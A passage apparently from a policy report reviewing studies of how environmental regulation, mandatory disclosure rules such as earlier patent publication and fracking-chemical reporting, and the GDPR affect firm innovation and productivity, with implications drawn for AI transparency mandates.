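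The published paper reports strong support for the weak version, qualified support for the narrow version and no support for the strong version. A 2007 working paper by Lanoie and colleagues, based on the same survey, reported qualified support for the strong version too, so the data can evidently be interpreted in more than one way. Only about a quarter of the plants replied (9 percent in France and 12 percent in the United States). The answers also reflect managers' own judgements. A manager whose plant is losing money may be quicker to call the rules strict, which would make strict rules look more harmful than they are.

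The working paper has another result relevant to capability. When total R&D spending replaced the environmental R&D budget in the analysis, its link with strictness was not statistically significant. This is consistent with plants redirecting their research without doing more of it, but does not prove it.

A survey at one date also cannot show whether the gains arrive later, as Porter and van der Linde expected. Lanoie and other co-authors examined this in 17 Quebec manufacturing industries, in a study that Ambec and colleagues summarise. Stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year, raised it slightly in the second, and raised it further in the third and fourth, more than offsetting the early loss. The effect was larger in industries that faced more outside competition. This fits poorly with one common explanation of the Porter hypothesis, overlooked savings, which researchers at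 Resources for the Future had expected to survive mainly where competition was weak.

A much larger American study found that losses grew with time. Under the Clean Air Act, the federal government classifies each county as meeting or failing its air quality standard for each of several pollutants. Plants that emit a pollutant face tougher rules in counties that fail the standard for it. In *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) used nearly 1.2 million annual plant records from 1972 to 1993 to compare polluting plants with other plants as counties moved in and out of compliance. They measured total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given quantity of labour, capital and materials.

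Under the tougher rules, productivity in the polluting plants fell by 2.6 percent. The paper treats this figure as an underestimate for two reasons. The data covered revenue but not physical output, so a plant that made less and charged more would look more productive than it was. The data also covered only the plants that stayed open, and the rules had probably closed some of those they hurt most. Correcting for both problems raised the estimated loss to 4.8 percent, worth about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, or 8.8 percent of manufacturing profits.

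To look at timing, the American study used a smaller sample of plants at least three years old. The loss was 1.7 percent when it counted only the rules in force that year, and 3.1 percent when it added the effects of the two previous years' rules. Since the gains in Quebec came mostly in the third and fourth years, the American study may have stopped slightly too early to see a recovery, but its results show no sign that one was coming.

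The one exception was rules on carbon monoxide, which appeared to raise productivity, especially at oil refineries. The effect became small and insignificant when refining was dropped from the list of heavy emitters, and it also shrank when earlier years' rules were included. Still, Ambec and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Eli Berman and Linda Bui in which refineries around Los Angeles were more productive than other American refineries despite stricter air pollution rules.

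For most industries, Greenstone and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of a net cost, because of their large sample and high-quality comparison. But the rules they studied mostly required plants to install specific equipment. Porter and van der Linde had predicted that such rules would fail, so the result provides little evidence about the flexible rules they recommended.

An average effect can also combine gains for some firms with losses for others. The OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* summarises a 2017 study in which Silvia Albrizio, Tomasz Koźluk and Vera Zipperer measured how changes in the strictness of national policy affected productivity growth over the following three years. Their data on individual firms contain over a million observations from 11 countries. After policy tightened, roughly the most productive fifth of firms gained,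 and the least productive half lost.

The same researchers found a more favourable result for whole industries in 17 countries. Industries close to the technological frontier grew more productive in the short term, and none did worse. The two findings are compatible if the weakest firms closed and their workers and capital moved to better ones. Data on the firms' ages give some support to this explanation, since firms further behind the frontier were less likely to survive.

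Two later studies give more support to the strong version, but both have weaknesses. *Causal Impact Of European Union Emission Trading Scheme On Firm Behaviour* (2021) matched German manufacturers inside and outside the EU carbon market and found that the regulated firms performed better, most clearly in the paper industry. The gain was significant only in the market's first year, which is very early for innovation to have improved performance. The paper suggests that firms may have bought more efficient equipment or made better use of what they had, but it could not establish the mechanism.

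Mansouri and Tounsi (2026), in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, examined 48 countries from 1995 to 2021. They found that environmental taxes raised productivity and R&D in developed economies and had little effect in developing ones. Countries with healthy industries may find it easier to raise such taxes, so they tried to isolate the part of the tax predicted by past carbon dioxide emissions and women's political empowerment. This works only if those factors affect productivity through the tax alone. Past emissions probably don't meet that condition, because they depend on how much industry a country has.

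### Flexible and prescriptive rules

The narrow version is the most relevant to how a government should write a rule, but it has the least evidence behind it, partly because "flexible" has two meanings. Porter and van der Linde wanted regulators to set a result and let firms choose the technology. Many later studies instead test whether taxes and tradable permits prompt more innovation than standards of any kind. The argument for taxes and permits is that they reward a firm for every further cut in pollution, whereas a firm that has met a standard gains nothing by going further.

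Even the first meaning is hard to apply to real laws. Jaffe and Palmer considered almost all American environmental rules too prescriptive to test the narrow version. Regulators rarely ordered firms to use a particular technology, but they often set the limit at what one technology could achieve. Firms that used that technology got their permits more easily and attracted less scrutiny. A rule written as a performance standard can therefore work much like a design standard.

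The best-known example of flexible regulation is the American market in sulphur dioxide permits, which Congress created for power plants in 1990. The older rules required scrubbers, which clean a plant's exhaust gases, to remove 70 or 90 percent of the sulphur, depending on the coal, so operators had no reason to remove more. The new system gave operators permits they could trade or save, and let them cut emissions however they liked.

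Lanoie and colleagues, drawing on work by Dallas Burtraw, report that many plants then switched to coal with less sulphur, coal suppliers began to compete harder on price, and operators learned to blend fuels and had a reason to improve their scrubbers. According to Ambec and colleagues, responsibility for sulphur within the companies moved from engineers and chemists to senior financial managers, who treated the permits as assets. Complying cost much less than forecasters had projected, though firms still bore a net cost.

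This is good evidence that letting companies choose how to comply lowers their costs. It is less clear how much invention the new system caused, because buying different coal requires little new technology and a before-and-after account has no comparison group. A Swedish example has similar strengths and limits. Sweden introduced a charge on nitrogen oxide emissions in 1992, and a study of 114 combustion plants found large reductions at little or no cost, partly because operators learned with experience (Ambec and colleagues).

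Statistical tests across firms and countries have produced conflicting results. *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector* (Herzer, 2025) found only five earlier studies of the narrow version. One was Lanoie and colleagues' survey study. The other four (Fabrizi and colleagues, 2018; Hassan and Rousselière, 2022; Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022; Prokop and colleagues, 2023) used an OECD index of how strict each country's policies are. Three of those four found the opposite of what the narrow version predicts. The table follows Herzer's account.

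| Study | Measure of innovation | Taxes and permits | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanoie and colleagues | Whether a plant has an environmental R&D budget | No clear effect (taxes only) | Performance standards positive; technology standards no clear effect |
| Fabrizi and colleagues | Green patents | Positive | Mostly no clear effect |
| Hassan and Rousselière | Green patents | No clear effect | Positive |
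| Zhang, Zheng and colleagues | Green patents | No clear effect | Positive |
| Prokop and colleagues | Green patents | Negative | Positive |
| Herzer | Private spending on environmental R&D | Positive | No clear effect |

Herzer argues that the OECD index caused much of the confusion. The 2014 edition counted subsidised prices for clean electricity as a market-based policy and put public funding for energy research in the same category as standards. If public funding produces patents, this grouping will make standards appear to produce them. The patent counts also included inventions from public laboratories, which have no compliance costs to reduce.

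Herzer therefore used a revised index, which puts both kinds of support in a separate category, and counted only private firms' spending on environmental research. A one-point rise in the strictness of taxes and permits was associated with about 37 percent more of this spending, while standards had no significant effect. These corrections are sensible, but the new test has only 176 observations from 14 countries, one of which contributes a single year, and it leaves out the United States, Germany and Japan.

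The results from the OECD's plant survey also appear to depend on which statistical model researchers choose. Lanoie and colleagues and two other teams used the same survey responses to compare types of policy, and each team got a different result. One of the other teams found no particular effect for any type. The other found some evidence that taxes encouraged environmental research and that technology standards discouraged it.

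Of these studies, only the one by Lanoie and colleagues separates performance standards from technology standards and finds a difference in the direction Porter and van der Linde predicted. Herzer's index puts both in one category. A regulator drafting an architecture mandate would therefore have very little statistical evidence for choosing between requiring a particular technology and requiring a result.

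Other features of a rule can matter as much as flexibility. Ambec and colleagues cite a study of American power companies in the 1970s, whose equipment grew older under air pollution rules. The rules were stricter for new plants than for existing ones, which gave companies a reason to keep old plants running. They also report a study in which stable policy was associated with more innovation, independently of its strictness or flexibility.

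### Meta-analyses

A meta-analysis collects the estimates from all studies that meet set criteria and analyses them together. This is meant to prevent selective citation, since a reviewer can usually find support for either side when hundreds of studies disagree. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) is a meta-analysis of how environmental rules affect productivity and competitiveness. Cohen and Tubb's team had identified more than 700 potentially relevant publications by 2013, according to Smart Prosperity Institute's *Porter Hypothesis Meta-Analysis*. The final analysis covers 103 publications, with over 2,000 estimates.

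Positive results were more likely in studies of states, regions or whole countries than in studies of plants, firms or industries, but the most likely result at both levels was statistically insignificant. The authors nevertheless consider their findings consistent with the strong version, in which strict but flexible rules make a country more competitive over time.

Supporters of regulation can point out that the typical study does not find the significant loss that the older theory predicted, and that results are more favourable at the national level, which was Porter's original subject. Sceptics can reply that the typical study does not find a significant gain either, and that results are less favourable for individual firms, which pay for compliance, than for countries.

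An effect can be real even when its estimate is statistically insignificant. If a study estimates a productivity loss of 1 percent with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 4 percent to a gain of about 2 percent. That range includes both Greenstone and colleagues' first estimate, a loss of 2.6 percent, and a modest Porter effect. Many such insignificant results rule out very large effects in either direction but not smaller ones.

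The better results at country level may arise because resources move from weak firms to strong ones, as in the OECD study, or because firms benefit from one another's research. But causation may also run the other way, since a country with a thriving economy can more easily afford strict rules. The evidence on trade is less favourable. Ambec and colleagues cite reviews which conclude that strict rules push some polluting industry abroad, although the effect is too small to be the main influence on trade and investment.

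The evidence for the weak version is more consistent. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined 58 papers and found that environmental regulation generally increases green innovation. It also reports that its results confirm the narrow version, but that is hard to reconcile with its finding that prescriptive command-and-control rules had the most consistent and effective influence on green innovation.

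Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis*, counted the conclusions of the 84 most cited papers on the hypothesis from 2016 to 2022. Researchers tested the weak version most often and usually confirmed it. They rejected the strong and narrow versions much more often, and they tested the narrow one least. The count gives small and large studies equal weight. The papers also used no common measure of innovation, productivity or environmental performance, so the count reflects how researchers in the field usually measure them.

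### Problems of measurement

Many of these studies measure how strict a rule is by what firms spend on compliance. If two firms face the same emissions limit, one might buy filters and pay 10 a year to run them, while the other redesigns its process and pays 2. A study based on compliance spending will treat the second firm as lightly regulated, although it responded as Porter hoped. If the redesign also made the firm more productive, the data will show high productivity alongside apparently weak regulation, and a success for the hypothesis will look like evidence against it.

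Spending can misstate the severity of regulation in other ways. Jaffe and Palmer pointed out that a very severe rule may close plants, leaving little spending to record. Ambec and colleagues add that high spending may simply mean that a plant is old. Managers' opinions and indices of government policy avoid these errors but introduce others, as the plant survey and the 2014 OECD index showed.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement between older and newer studies. Many early studies compared productivity with the rules in force in the same year, which left no time for innovation. Ambec and colleagues report Leena Lankoski's suggestion that this is one reason later studies, which use longer lags, find more favourable results. Another possible reason they give is that governments now use more taxes and permits, and customers care more about green products. If so, the newer results may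 be accurate for recent environmental rules without showing that the older results were wrong.

Publication bias may also distort these findings, because researchers are more likely to write up a clear effect than an unclear one, and journals are more likely to accept it. The many insignificant estimates in Cohen and Tubb's collection suggest that null results do reach print in this field, though some may be minor results in papers whose main finding was significant. The bias could be worse in studies of green innovation, where most researchers expect a positive result. Lah and Kotnik's review adds another filter by including only frequently cited papers.

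### Regulators' forecasts of cost

Debate over a proposed rule usually depends on a forecast of its cost. In The Environmental Forum's *The Porter Hypothesis* (1999), the economist Richard Morgenstern described a comparison of such forecasts with the actual costs of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. Regulatory agencies had overestimated the total cost of 12 rules and underestimated that of 6. Few rules are checked this way, so the sample may not be typical.

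Morgenstern thought unforeseen innovation was probably an important explanation. But many of the errors arose because agencies had often overestimated how much pollution a rule would remove, rather than the cost of removing each unit. A rule that achieves less than planned will tend to cost less than planned, even without innovation. The exception was the small group of rules that used economic incentives. For these, agencies consistently overestimated the cost per unit, as one would expect if firms that can choose their own methods find cheaper ones than the regulator had foreseen.

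## Statistical studies of mandatory disclosure

Unlike a pollution limit, which makes a firm change its own process, a disclosure rule can leave the process unchanged but passes the firm's knowledge to others. The disclosing firm bears a proprietary cost, the loss it suffers when rivals use what it has revealed. The rivals receive a spillover, like the two firms in the earlier example that could both use the same research. A study of disclosing firms may therefore find harm where a study of their rivals finds a benefit.

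Most mandates put each firm on both sides of this exchange. Suppose that a research project costs a firm c and would earn it v if the firm kept the results secret. Disclosure reduces those earnings by p, the proprietary cost. It also saves the firm s, because rivals' disclosures show what has worked and what it need not repeat. The firm does the research if

v − p > c − s.

The mandate strengthens the firm's incentive when the amount it saves by reading its rivals' disclosures (s) is larger than the amount it loses by disclosing its own results (p), and weakens it when p is larger. Suppose a project costs 10 and would earn 15 in secret. If the firm loses 6 through disclosure and saves nothing, the project would earn only 9, so the firm drops it. Its rivals then gain nothing, because there are no results to disclose. If the firm also saves 2 by reading its rivals' disclosures, the project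 costs 8 and goes ahead.

### Earlier publication of patents

A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to stop others from using an invention, in return for publishing how it works. Before late 2000, the United States patent office kept each application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 brought publication forward to 18 months after filing for most new applications. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the change because they expected it to harm inventors.

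*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) used this law to measure the effect of earlier disclosure. It matched 316,563 American patents with their European "twins", which covered the same inventions, and compared how often later patents cited each. The twins served as a comparison group because the European Patent Office had always published applications at 18 months. Comparing only American patents from before and after the law would have mixed its effect with that of the dot-com crash. Because twins describe the same invention, differences in quality largely cancel out.

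After the law took effect, American patents received 14.7 percent more citations over ten years, relative to their twins. They also received their first few citations 25 to 29 percent sooner. Some of that speedup is automatic, because nobody can cite a patent before it is visible. The rise in the number of citations is better evidence that knowledge spread, because the count began only when each patent became public. Citations fell in the first three years and rose only later. The twin method probably understates the effect, because anyone who checked the European records could already read about these inventions.

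The law also seems to have reduced duplicated work. Hegde and colleagues measured how much each patent's technology classes overlapped with those of later patents in the same field. Overlap rose by 12 percent at the middle of the similarity range but fell by about 2 percent among the most similar patents, as one would expect if inventors borrowed more from related inventions but avoided repeating them. However, that fall did not appear when the researchers compared the patents' text instead of their classes, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on citations.

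To study research spending, Hegde and colleagues used differences in how long the patent office took to grant patents. It took about 48 months for patents on transmitting digital information but 19 months for those on artificial flowers, wigs and masks, so the law sped up publication much more for some firms than for others. Listed firms whose exposure to the law was one standard deviation higher, equal to publication about 16 months sooner, increased their R&D by 4 percent. The researchers estimate that raising the R&D tax credit by 6 to 16 percentage points would have a similar effect.

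This is a substantial gain from a rule that only changed a publication date. But a firm in a slow field both revealed its own inventions sooner and saw its rivals' inventions sooner, so the 4 percent combines the effects of p and s. *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures* (Kim and Valentine, 2021) separates the two. Innovation rose at firms whose rivals revealed more under the law, and fell at firms whose own disclosures reached competitors. Firms therefore bore proprietary costs even when they had patents.

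The law limited those costs in two further ways. Applicants who gave up foreign protection could keep an application secret until the office granted the patent, and 8.6 percent of successful applicants did so. Once they had the patent, owners of published applications could also claim royalties from anyone who had used the invention since publication. Hegde and colleagues expected that some inventors would otherwise have preferred to delay disclosure. Their design cannot separate the effect of earlier publication from the effects of these protections. R&D rose most in fields where many applicants opted out, perhaps because firms there could hide their most sensitive inventions while reading other firms' published applications.

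Publication also helps only people who can use what they read. Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, found that publishing a patent a year earlier raised citations by 12 percent. It did little to spread ideas to distant fields, as the extra citations came slightly more often from closely related technologies than before. Citations grew about twice as much in patents filed through specialist patent attorney firms, which are skilled at searching the literature.

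An older policy made patents easier to read without changing their publication dates. Between 1975 and 1997, the patent office opened 59 patent libraries, which were the only places outside its headquarters where the public could see and search the full documents. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger's *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (2018), which they summarise for the Cato Institute, compared the areas around these libraries with those around nearby government document libraries that held no patent collection. Local patenting per person rose by 17 percent after a patent library opened, and the new patents received no fewer citations than earlier ones. The effect faded beyond about 15 miles and was absent for libraries that opened after patents went online.

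Inventors' legal rights were the same everywhere, so this study isolates the value of access to technical information better than the study of the 1999 law does. Gains were largest among young companies and in chemistry, where a formula is hard to describe vaguely. But the design measures only the effect on people who read patents. The inventors whose patents became easier to read lived all over the country, so any losses they suffered would have affected both groups of areas and canceled out in the comparison.

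### How investors responded

Mandatory disclosure can affect investors as well as rivals. IESE's *When patent disclosure attracts the wrong crowd* (2026) describes a study by Ivan Blanco, Sergio Garcia and David Wehrheim of 1,916 firms that did research between 1999 and 2002. The firms most affected by the 1999 law attracted more short-term investors before their applications became public, while long-term investors did not change their holdings. The short-term investors looked for early signs of a promising patent, such as a rise in hiring, then bought shares and sold them once the news was public.

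IESE warns that such shareholders put pressure on innovative firms that need long-term plans. In a model Lucas Mahieux describes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, mandatory disclosure gives managers little reason to innovate if they care enough about the short-term share price. But the finding about shareholders concerns who owned the shares, and a change of owners need not reduce research. *The Mitigating Effect of Pending Patent Disclosure on Myopic R&D Underinvestment* found that earlier publication reduced underinvestment in research, especially at firms under pressure to meet earnings targets, possibly because investors could now see what the spending had produced. Together with the 4 percent rise in R&D, this suggests that any harm from short-term shareholders did not outweigh the law's benefits at listed firms.

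### Firms that must publish their accounts

The evidence from European rules on company accounts is less favourable. EU law requires limited-liability companies to publish full accounts, including an income statement and a report that covers strategy and research. Countries may exempt smaller private firms, which then usually publish only a shortened balance sheet. Accounts can show a rival which markets are profitable, how fast a firm is growing and how much it spends on research, though they do not explain how a product works.

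In the working paper *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (2019, revised 2025), Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke studied these rules in up to 26 countries from 2000 to 2018. They used the fact that each country sets its own size limits, which affect industries differently. An exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees, for example, covers fewer firms in an industry that needs many workers than in one that relies on machinery. They applied each country's limits to each industry's Europe-wide distribution of firm sizes, so their measure of regulation does not change if firms in one country grow faster because they innovate more. Their innovation data came mainly from a confidential EU survey, so firms had little reason to hide their research from it.

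When mandatory disclosure rules covered an extra 10 percent of an industry's firms, the share of firms that innovated fell by 1.8 percentage points, or about 5 percent of its average level. Innovation spending by the average firm fell by 16 percent, but the industry's total spending did not fall significantly.

The average can fall while the total does not because Breuer and colleagues averaged the logarithms of firms' spending, which gives a proportional cut at a small firm the same weight as one at a large firm. Suppose nine small firms spend 1 each and a large firm spends 91. If three small firms stop and the large one raises its spending to 94, the total stays at 100, but the average of the logarithms falls and three of the ten firms no longer innovate.

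Something like this appears to have happened in Europe. Small firms cut back most, and large firms increased their total spending. The rules reduced innovation among firms that had to disclose but raised it among firms that learned from the disclosures of their competitors, customers and suppliers. Accounting for these two effects separately increased the estimated loss from an industry's own disclosure from 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points. Firms also introduced fewer innovations of their own, but their adoption of other firms' innovations did not fall significantly.

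A German reform provides a second test. Before 2007 the government barely enforced its disclosure rules, and only 5 to 10 percent of limited-liability firms complied. New fines and a central register raised compliance to over 90 percent, and more than 900,000 firms' accounts became public for the first time. Innovation then fell in local markets with more limited-liability firms, compared with markets where more firms had a legal form the rules didn't cover. Total local spending fell too, mainly in niche markets with only one or two firms. In the terms used earlier, such a firm has a high p, because rivals may not have known how profitable its niche was, and a low s, because it has at most one local rival to learn from.

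The reform overlapped with the financial crisis, which might have hit limited-liability firms harder. But these firms reported less difficulty financing innovation after the reform, and the European comparison, which does not depend on changes over time, gave similar results. Profit margins and the share of sales from new products also fell, as one would expect if rivals were taking some of the gains from innovation.

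The shift towards large firms is harder to interpret. The largest companies always had to publish their accounts, so the size limits changed only how much they could read about other firms. Breuer and colleagues could not tell whether large firms are naturally better at using such information or gained only because the rule added no new duty for them. A mandate that applied to large firms for the first time might therefore have a different effect.

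### Technical disclosure without patents

A Pennsylvania law on shale gas is closer than patents or accounts to a rule that makes firms reveal technical secrets. To release gas from shale, operators pump water, sand and chemicals into the rock, and the choice of chemicals can strongly affect how much gas a well produces. Operators kept their chemical mixtures secret instead of patenting them, as AI developers often do with technical details.

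From February 2011, Pennsylvania required gas well operators to tell the state regulator which chemicals they used. In practice, rivals could hardly see these reports. Visitors had to book an appointment three or four weeks ahead and could read about 25 documents a day, and some documents were missing. In April 2012, the state required operators to publish the same information on a public website. For *Learning by Viewing?* (2021), Fetter, Steck and colleagues obtained the earlier reports and compared the chemicals and gas output of 4,862 wells.

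Different operators' mixtures became more alike when the later operator could see which chemicals the earlier well used. Wells also produced more gas if their mixture resembled those of productive firms, but only if those firms' mixtures were public. For one operator in the north-east of the state, the model predicts that moving from low to high similarity would raise early output by 29 percent, from 403 to 520 thousand cubic feet per foot of well. It is surprising that similarity helped only when the information was public, since a mixture should work equally well whether copied or found by chance. The researchers suggest that public reports also showed each well's location, so other operators could learn what kind of rock the mixture suited.

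The drawback was less experimentation. At the most productive quarter of firms, the share of wells using experimental mixtures fell from 15 percent before the public rule to 5.7 percent afterwards, according to NBER's *Fracking Disclosures by Firms Spur Productivity, Slow Innovation* (2019). These were the firms whose experiments others copied most. The rule may not have caused all of this before-and-after drop, because an industry may experiment less anyway as it learns what works. The evidence on copying is stronger, because publication dates varied from well to well. Operators could ask to withhold individual chemicals as trade secrets, so a stricter rule might have discouraged experiments more.

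Fetter and colleagues did not estimate whether the gain from copying outweighed the loss of experiments. The answer may depend on when one measures. Suppose a leading firm has a performance of 100, three followers stay at 70 percent of its level, and all four improve by 10 percent a year. A disclosure rule immediately lifts the followers to 95 percent of the leader's level but slows yearly improvement to 7 percent. Average performance is then higher than it would have been without the rule for almost eight years, and lower after that. The leader's performance is lower from the first year. Someone who looked only at average performance in the early years would judge the rule a success, even though it had slowed progress at the frontier.

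### Why the results differ

Legal protection explains part of the difference between these studies. A patent holder can publish an invention and still sue a rival that copies it, which keeps p low while everyone benefits from s. But a firm that publishes its accounts has no claim against a rival that notices its high margins and enters the same market. Breuer and colleagues found that larger European firms held more patents where the accounting rules covered more of their industry. This fits the idea that firms look for legal protection when secrecy becomes harder, as does the fall in experiments among Pennsylvania's leading operators.

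The effect of disclosure also depends on the kind of knowledge disclosed. A patent describes how to make something, so a reader can build on it, whereas financial accounts mostly show where a firm makes money. A rival can use accounts to take the firm's customers without learning anything that improves its own technology, so publishing them can cause the firm a large loss while spreading little useful knowledge. The European results may therefore overstate the harm technical disclosure would do to innovation, even if the disclosed technology had no legal protection.

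The studies also cover different firms. Hegde and colleagues' result on R&D applies only to publicly listed companies, so it does not show whether small private American firms did less research after 1999. Most of the listed companies are far larger than the private firms that cut back in Europe. Large European firms also increased their innovation spending, so the two results may be more consistent than they seem.

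None of these studies compares the same technical disclosure with and without a right to exclude copiers, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to that right. The most direct evidence on unprotected technical knowledge is from Pennsylvania, but it covers only one industry, where a published list of ingredients was enough to copy from. Where copying also takes rare skills or expensive equipment, both p and s would probably be smaller.

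Pennsylvania's first rule also shows that a regulator can receive technical information without rivals seeing it, and New York's confidential reports on AI incidents work similarly. Confidential reporting should largely avoid proprietary costs, but it prevents the copying that made other operators' wells more productive. A confidential mandate would have to offset its compliance cost in some other way, such as by leading developers to discover something useful about their own models.

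## Statistical studies of data protection law and size-based rules

The largest regulatory test on digital firms so far is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became law in 2016 and took effect in May 2018. It covers any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever it is based. A firm needs a legal basis, such as consent, for each use of the data. It must state its purpose in advance, collect no more than it needs, and keep records that show it complied. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger.

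The GDPR partly resembles an AI transparency mandate. A firm that must delete a customer's records on request has to know where those records are and which of its systems use them, and many firms had to reorganise their data to find out. But the GDPR also makes some data, an input to innovation, difficult or impossible to use. A transparency mandate that did not restrict the use of training data would not have this effect, so in this respect the GDPR results may overstate how much such a mandate would slow innovation.

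Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), in *Innovation and the GDPR*, reviewed the research, expecting to find modest effects at most. They concluded that the law is reducing innovation in Europe on balance, although most of the measured effects are small and most of the data stop around 2021. Surveys of German firms are more negative. In 2019, 14 percent of firms told the digital industry association Bitkom that the GDPR had made innovation projects fail or stopped them from starting, and the figure has been at least 56 percent every year since. In a 2019 survey by the research institute ZEW, 35 percent of firms said that the law complicated innovation, 40 percent saw no effect and under 5 percent said it helped. These surveys suggest that the harm is widespread, but they don't measure how much innovation Europe lost.

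### New products and improved ones

*The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) used annual survey data on 6,190 German firms from 2011 to 2020 to estimate the loss. Nearly every firm has to comply with the GDPR, so the study had no unregulated comparison group and relied on a 2019 question about whether data protection law had helped or hindered a firm's innovation. About 36 percent of firms reported an effect, mostly negative. The researchers compared the firms that reported an effect with similar firms that reported none, before and after 2018.

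At the affected firms, the share of sales from incremental innovations, meaning products new to the firm but already on its market, rose by 1.8 percentage points. The share from radical innovations, which were also new to the market, fell by 0.9 points. The share from all new products did not change significantly. Radical innovations made up 2.0 percent of affected firms' sales after the law took effect, and the estimate implies that they would otherwise have made up about 2.9 percent, so their share fell by nearly a third.

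The shift was concentrated in young firms and knowledge-intensive industries. The table shows percentage-point changes in the share of sales, and "no clear effect" means the estimate was not significant even at the 10 percent level.

| Affected firms | Incremental innovations | Radical innovations |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.8 | −0.9 |
| Fewer than 20 employees | +1.8 | −1.6 |
| 100 or more employees | No clear effect | No clear effect |
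| Up to 15 years old | +3.2 | −3.0 |
| More than 30 years old | +2.1 | No clear effect |
| Knowledge-intensive industries | +3.6 | −2.0 |
| Other industries | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The main weakness is that managers decided which group their firm belonged to. A manager whose ambitious project had failed for other reasons might have blamed the law, which would exaggerate the loss. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in any year before 2018, and the effect disappeared when the researchers treated 2014 or 2016 as the law's start date.

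Blind and colleagues see the rise in incremental innovation as something like a Porter effect. To comply, firms had to review how they stored and used data, and in doing so they found ways to improve existing products. In an early 2020 survey of German IT and knowledge-intensive service firms, 36 percent said the review had improved their IT routines. Compliance also took up resources that firms could have spent on entirely new products. The researchers also suspect that the law made data harder to obtain for AI, which accounted for almost a fifth of German sales from radical innovations in 2018.

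Martin and von Grafenstein offer a less favourable reading, in which firms merely redesigned products to make them legal. Suppose a software company has sales of 100, of which 5 come from a program that it has to rebuild to comply. If the change is big enough, the survey will count that 5 as sales from an innovation, even if customers pay the same as before. The incremental share then rises by five percentage points, although nobody is better off, except perhaps in privacy.

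The evidence fits this second reading better for most firms. Even firms that called the law an obstacle raised their incremental share by 1.6 points, so they evidently did not think the new products made up for the trouble. A Porter effect may well have occurred in the small group that said the law had helped, about 4 percent of all firms, which gained 5.5 points and showed no statistically clear loss of radical innovation. Both readings are consistent with the weak version of the hypothesis, since firms innovated in response to the rule, but neither supports the strong version, because total sales from new products did not clearly rise and the study did not measure profits.

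### Patents and AI

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied 276,638 patenting firms outside the EU, many of which must follow the GDPR because they serve European consumers. They compared firms in industries that sold more of their output to those consumers with firms in industries that sold less. Among technology firms, greater exposure to the EU was associated with a 2.1 percent fall in profits after the law took effect. Sales did not change, which suggests that higher costs caused the fall. The GDPR also sped up patenting in related technologies. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, the total number of new patents stayed the same, so compliance research probably displaced other research.

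The fall in profits seemed to fade after a year, and the costs that rose most were one-off expenses. This would mean that the GDPR set firms back only temporarily. But only about 5 percent of the observations came from 2019 and 0.3 percent from 2020, so a lasting loss would have been hard to detect. Frey and Presidente also do not claim that the GDPR caused the fall, because exposure to European consumers may be correlated with other things that affect profits.

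For AI itself, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, sorted patent applications from 57 countries by how much data the technology needs. Martin and von Grafenstein report the results for EU companies. Patents on data-saving methods, such as rule-based systems and synthetic data, rose by 1.6 percent. Patents on data-intensive methods, chiefly deep learning, fell by 1.5 percent, and all AI patents fell by 1.1 percent. (The article *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?* quotes the first two figures as percentage points, so their exact size is unclear.)

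This is an example of directed technical change. The law made data more expensive, so firms worked on methods that use less of it. The shift had brought no advantage by 2021, when the data end. American companies remained far ahead even in data-saving patents, and total patents fell, which suggests that the added work did not fully replace what firms gave up. Today's large models rely on deep learning, so even a small shift away from it could have reduced Europe's capability by more than the patent count suggests, though patents alone can't establish that.

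Firms increasingly see data protection law as a problem for AI. In Bitkom's surveys, the share of firms that said it obstructed their use of AI rose from 34 percent in 2022 and 2023 to 52 percent in 2024. ZEW's figure rose from 13 percent in 2020 to 24 percent in 2024. Part of the increase may be because more firms were trying to use AI.

Cao and Kretschmer (2025) found the opposite pattern in American finance. Five years after the GDPR took effect, major financial corporations with a larger share of their business in Europe had invested more in machine learning and had more AI innovations that raised revenue. The proposed explanation is that AI and GDPR compliance both require a company to standardise and track its data. Managers tend to put off this costly reorganisation, and the law made them do it. This closely matches the models in which a rule helps managers who postpone worthwhile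 investments.

But the sample contained only 11 firms, so one or two unusual companies could have produced the result. Martin and von Grafenstein add that these firms were rich, already held vast amounts of data, and could use their reorganised systems under looser American rules. Research on a Californian privacy law also shows the advantage of already having data. After the law passed, voice AI companies that collected plenty of their own data pulled ahead of those that had to buy it. Cao and Kretschmer's mechanism is plausible, but it probably helps a large bank much more than a start-up.

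### Three disputed results

The best-known estimate of harm from the GDPR comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Its model of the market implies that consumers' gains from apps fell by about a third in the long run.

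Martin and von Grafenstein report several objections from Kollnig and Binns (2022). Google had changed its review process and deliberately removed low-quality apps around the same time. Apple's store showed no comparable wave of exits, although the GDPR applies there too, and Europe provided less than 18 percent of the Play Store's app revenue. These objections are serious, especially the comparison with Apple. The law may have discouraged some apps, but the one-third figure is not a reliable estimate of how many.

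The second dispute is about cloud computing. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng (2024) compared European and American customers of one global provider. By 2020, the Europeans stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing power than the Americans, relative to earlier trends. They inferred that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20 percent.

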